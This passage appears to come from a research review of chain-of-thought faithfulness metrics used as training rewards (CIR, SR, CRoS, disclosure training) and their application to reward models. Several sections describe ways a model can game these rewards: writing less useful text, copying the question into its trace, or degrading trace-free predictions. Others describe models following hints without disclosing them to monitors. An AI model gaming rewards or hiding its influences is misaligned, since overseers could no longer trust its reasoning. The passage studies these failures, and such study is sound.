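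$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For a reward model, *p* could be the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer with the higher reward is preferred.

Suppose a trace for the coat problem has four sentences of equal length, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 once the division appears. The divergence between the two probabilities is 0.102. If we cut the trace only at the ends of sentences, CIR is 0.025 when the division comes in the second sentence and 0.076 when it comes in the last. Delaying the division triples CIR, even though the reasoning matters equally in both cases.

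Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses another language model as a verifier. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace, then ask the verifier for an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every step.

When the researchers rewarded only final answers, SR fell on 17 of the 40 reasoning tasks, much as CIR did. They then tried two remedies. In one, a stronger model wrote example traces for eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. The researchers trained the smaller model to imitate these traces, but not the final answers, before the usual reinforcement learning.

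| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. The original traces on these tasks had probably been unimportant because they were poor, rather than because the tasks needed no reasoning.

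The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, much as a trace-only reward model could copy the answers. To check for this, the researchers also deleted paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Scrambling the trace instead of cutting it

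In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards based on truncation can backfire. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of puzzle with several rewards. In the table, Early Answering is Lanham and colleagues' truncation test used as a reward. The last column covers cases where a hint changed the answer.

| Added to the reward for correct answers | Tokens per trace | Informative steps, % | Accuracy on five new kinds of puzzle, % | Hint acknowledged, % |
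|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,890 | 52 | 41.8 | 18.8 |
| Early Answering | 350 | 41 | 34.2 | 4.8 |
| CIR | 316 | 31 | 34.2 | 10.7 |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 54 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

The researchers suggest that a model can raise a truncation score by writing less useful text, which makes its final answer partly a guess that changes easily wherever the trace is cut. Models trained on truncation rewards explicitly derived the final answer in only 27 to 30 per cent of their traces, compared with 74 per cent under CRoS.

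Rewarding the effect of inserted mistakes caused a different problem. The share of traces containing self-correction fell from 18 to 12 per cent, presumably because a model that corrects mistakes is less affected by them and so earns less reward.

These results only partly conflict with the finding that a CIR reward leaves accuracy unchanged. On new examples of the puzzles used in training, the CIR model scored 32.5 per cent, only 2 points below the model trained on correct answers alone. The larger loss was on unfamiliar puzzles, where the CIR model scored below the untrained model's 37.0 per cent.

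CRoS keeps every line of the trace and changes the order. If ℓ(*z*) is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer after trace *z*, and *z̃*₁ to *z̃*_M are scrambled versions, the score is

$$F=\ell(z)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde z_j)$$

The researchers used two scrambled versions of each trace. Only sampled traces that reach the correct answer get a bonus, which is larger for those with a higher *F*.

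To test the measures, the researchers inserted a sentence that revealed the answer and varied its position in the trace. The Early Answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the inserted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. The Early Answering result fits the coat calculation, in which moving one sentence changed CIR. These ranges overstate how stable CRoS is compared with the other measures, because the scores use different scales. Relative to its lowest value, the CRoS score varied by about 70 per cent, more than the inserted-mistake score, which varied by 50 per cent.

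A frozen copy of the original model computes ℓ, so *F* measures how much that copy relies on the order of the steps. The trained model's reliance could be greater or smaller. The higher rate of acknowledged hints is separate evidence that CRoS changed the model's traces, but it measures how often the model mentions the hints.

CRoS also made the model more susceptible to hints, which swayed it at a rate of 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training with the reward for correct answers alone and 0.106 before training. The CRoS model acknowledged the hint in a larger share of its hint-driven answers than the original model did. But if these rates cover the same cases as the acknowledgement figures, about 14 per cent of the CRoS model's answers followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. CRoS also made the model less likely to decline unanswerable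 questions. The researchers think both effects may occur because the model relies more on the trace and carries whatever it writes there into its answer.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to disclose when information added to a prompt influenced their answers. One method used reinforcement learning in which a trace earned 4 points if the answer followed the added information and the trace cited it as a reason, lost 2 if only one of these was true, and got 0 if neither was.

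The researchers' measure of disclosure allows for the chance that a model would have given the suggested answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer 80 per cent of the time with the hint and 20 per cent without it. At least three quarters of the suggested answers given with the hint are due to the hint. If a monitor finds the hint's influence in 60 per cent of the traces behind all these answers, its detection rate for the answers the hint caused is between 47 and 80 per cent. Hint tests that count every matching answer as an effect of the hint do not account for this uncertainty.

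Fu and colleagues tried three training methods on three models, with three monitors. A score based on the upper limit improved in all 27 combinations, and one based on the lower limit improved in 26. They state that the gains don't establish better faithfulness. They never altered a trace, so their experiments don't show whether answers depend on the trace.

The reward would also need to change for a reward model. A trace earns the highest reward when the added information influences the answer, so a scorer trained this way could learn to favour long responses, provided the trace included that preference.

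### What should carry over to reward models

The experiments with CIR, SR, CRoS and disclosure training all used models that solve problems or answer questions. Removing *x* has the same consequence for any scorer, because that consequence follows from the architecture. But the accuracy figures don't transfer to reward models, which have to convey the merits of several long answers rather than the answer to one question.

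The weakness of truncation rewards should carry over because it comes from the measure itself. LatentRM's template would limit how short the traces could get, but their comments could still become vague.

The benefits of CRoS are less likely to carry over to evaluations. Steps in a calculation build on each other, so scrambling them damages the calculation. An evaluation often consists of separate comments on correctness, tone and length, which make sense in any order. A scorer could rely on every comment and still get a CRoS score near zero. For evaluations, it would be better to reverse one comment at a time, as Terentowicz and colleagues did when they tested judges.

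Comparing each trace with an empty one would not work as a reward for LatentRM's generator. The reward would be

$$\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)-\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,\varnothing)$$

The second term is the same for all eight traces of an input, so it disappears when LatentRM subtracts their average reward. CRoS likewise leaves out measures that replace the whole trace with filler, because the replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

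Developers could train the scorer to increase this difference instead, but the scorer could do so by getting worse at predicting the human ranking without the trace. If it gives the human ranking a probability of 0.9 with the trace and 0.55 without it, the difference in log probability is 0.49. Lowering the 0.55 to 0.1 raises the difference to 2.20, though the scorer predicts no better with the trace than before. Freezing the scorer prevents this, but then training doesn't make the scorer rely on the trace.

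Preference labels add a further risk because they can be wrong. CRoS gives its bonus only to traces with correct answers, which is safer for puzzles than for preferences. If a careless annotator chose Answer 2 in the coat example, the bonus would go to whichever trace praising that answer's headings had the most influence on the score. A scorer that relied more on its trace would also be less able to recover when the trace was wrong.

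In the table, "by design" means the architecture ensures the property, and "rewarded" means training rewards it directly. "Rose" and "fell" describe changes measured in problem-solving models, compared with training on correct answers alone. A dash means the constraint doesn't target the property and the experiments don't show an effect on it.

| Constraint | Causal dependence | Sufficiency | Verbalisation | Trace agrees with verbal score | Rationale agreement |
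|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRM's likelihood training | – | – | – | – | – |
| Combined reward for verdicts and reasons | – | – | – | contradictions rare | rewarded |
| Scorer reads only the trace | by design, if it beats chance | by design for the scorer, not for a person | – | – | – |
| Example traces before reinforcement learning | rose | rose | – | – | – |
| CIR reward | rewarded | rose | fell | – | – |
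| SR reward | rose | rewarded | fell | – | – |
| CRoS reward | rewarded, for the order of steps in a frozen model | – | rose | – | – |
| Disclosure training | – | – | rewarded | – | – |
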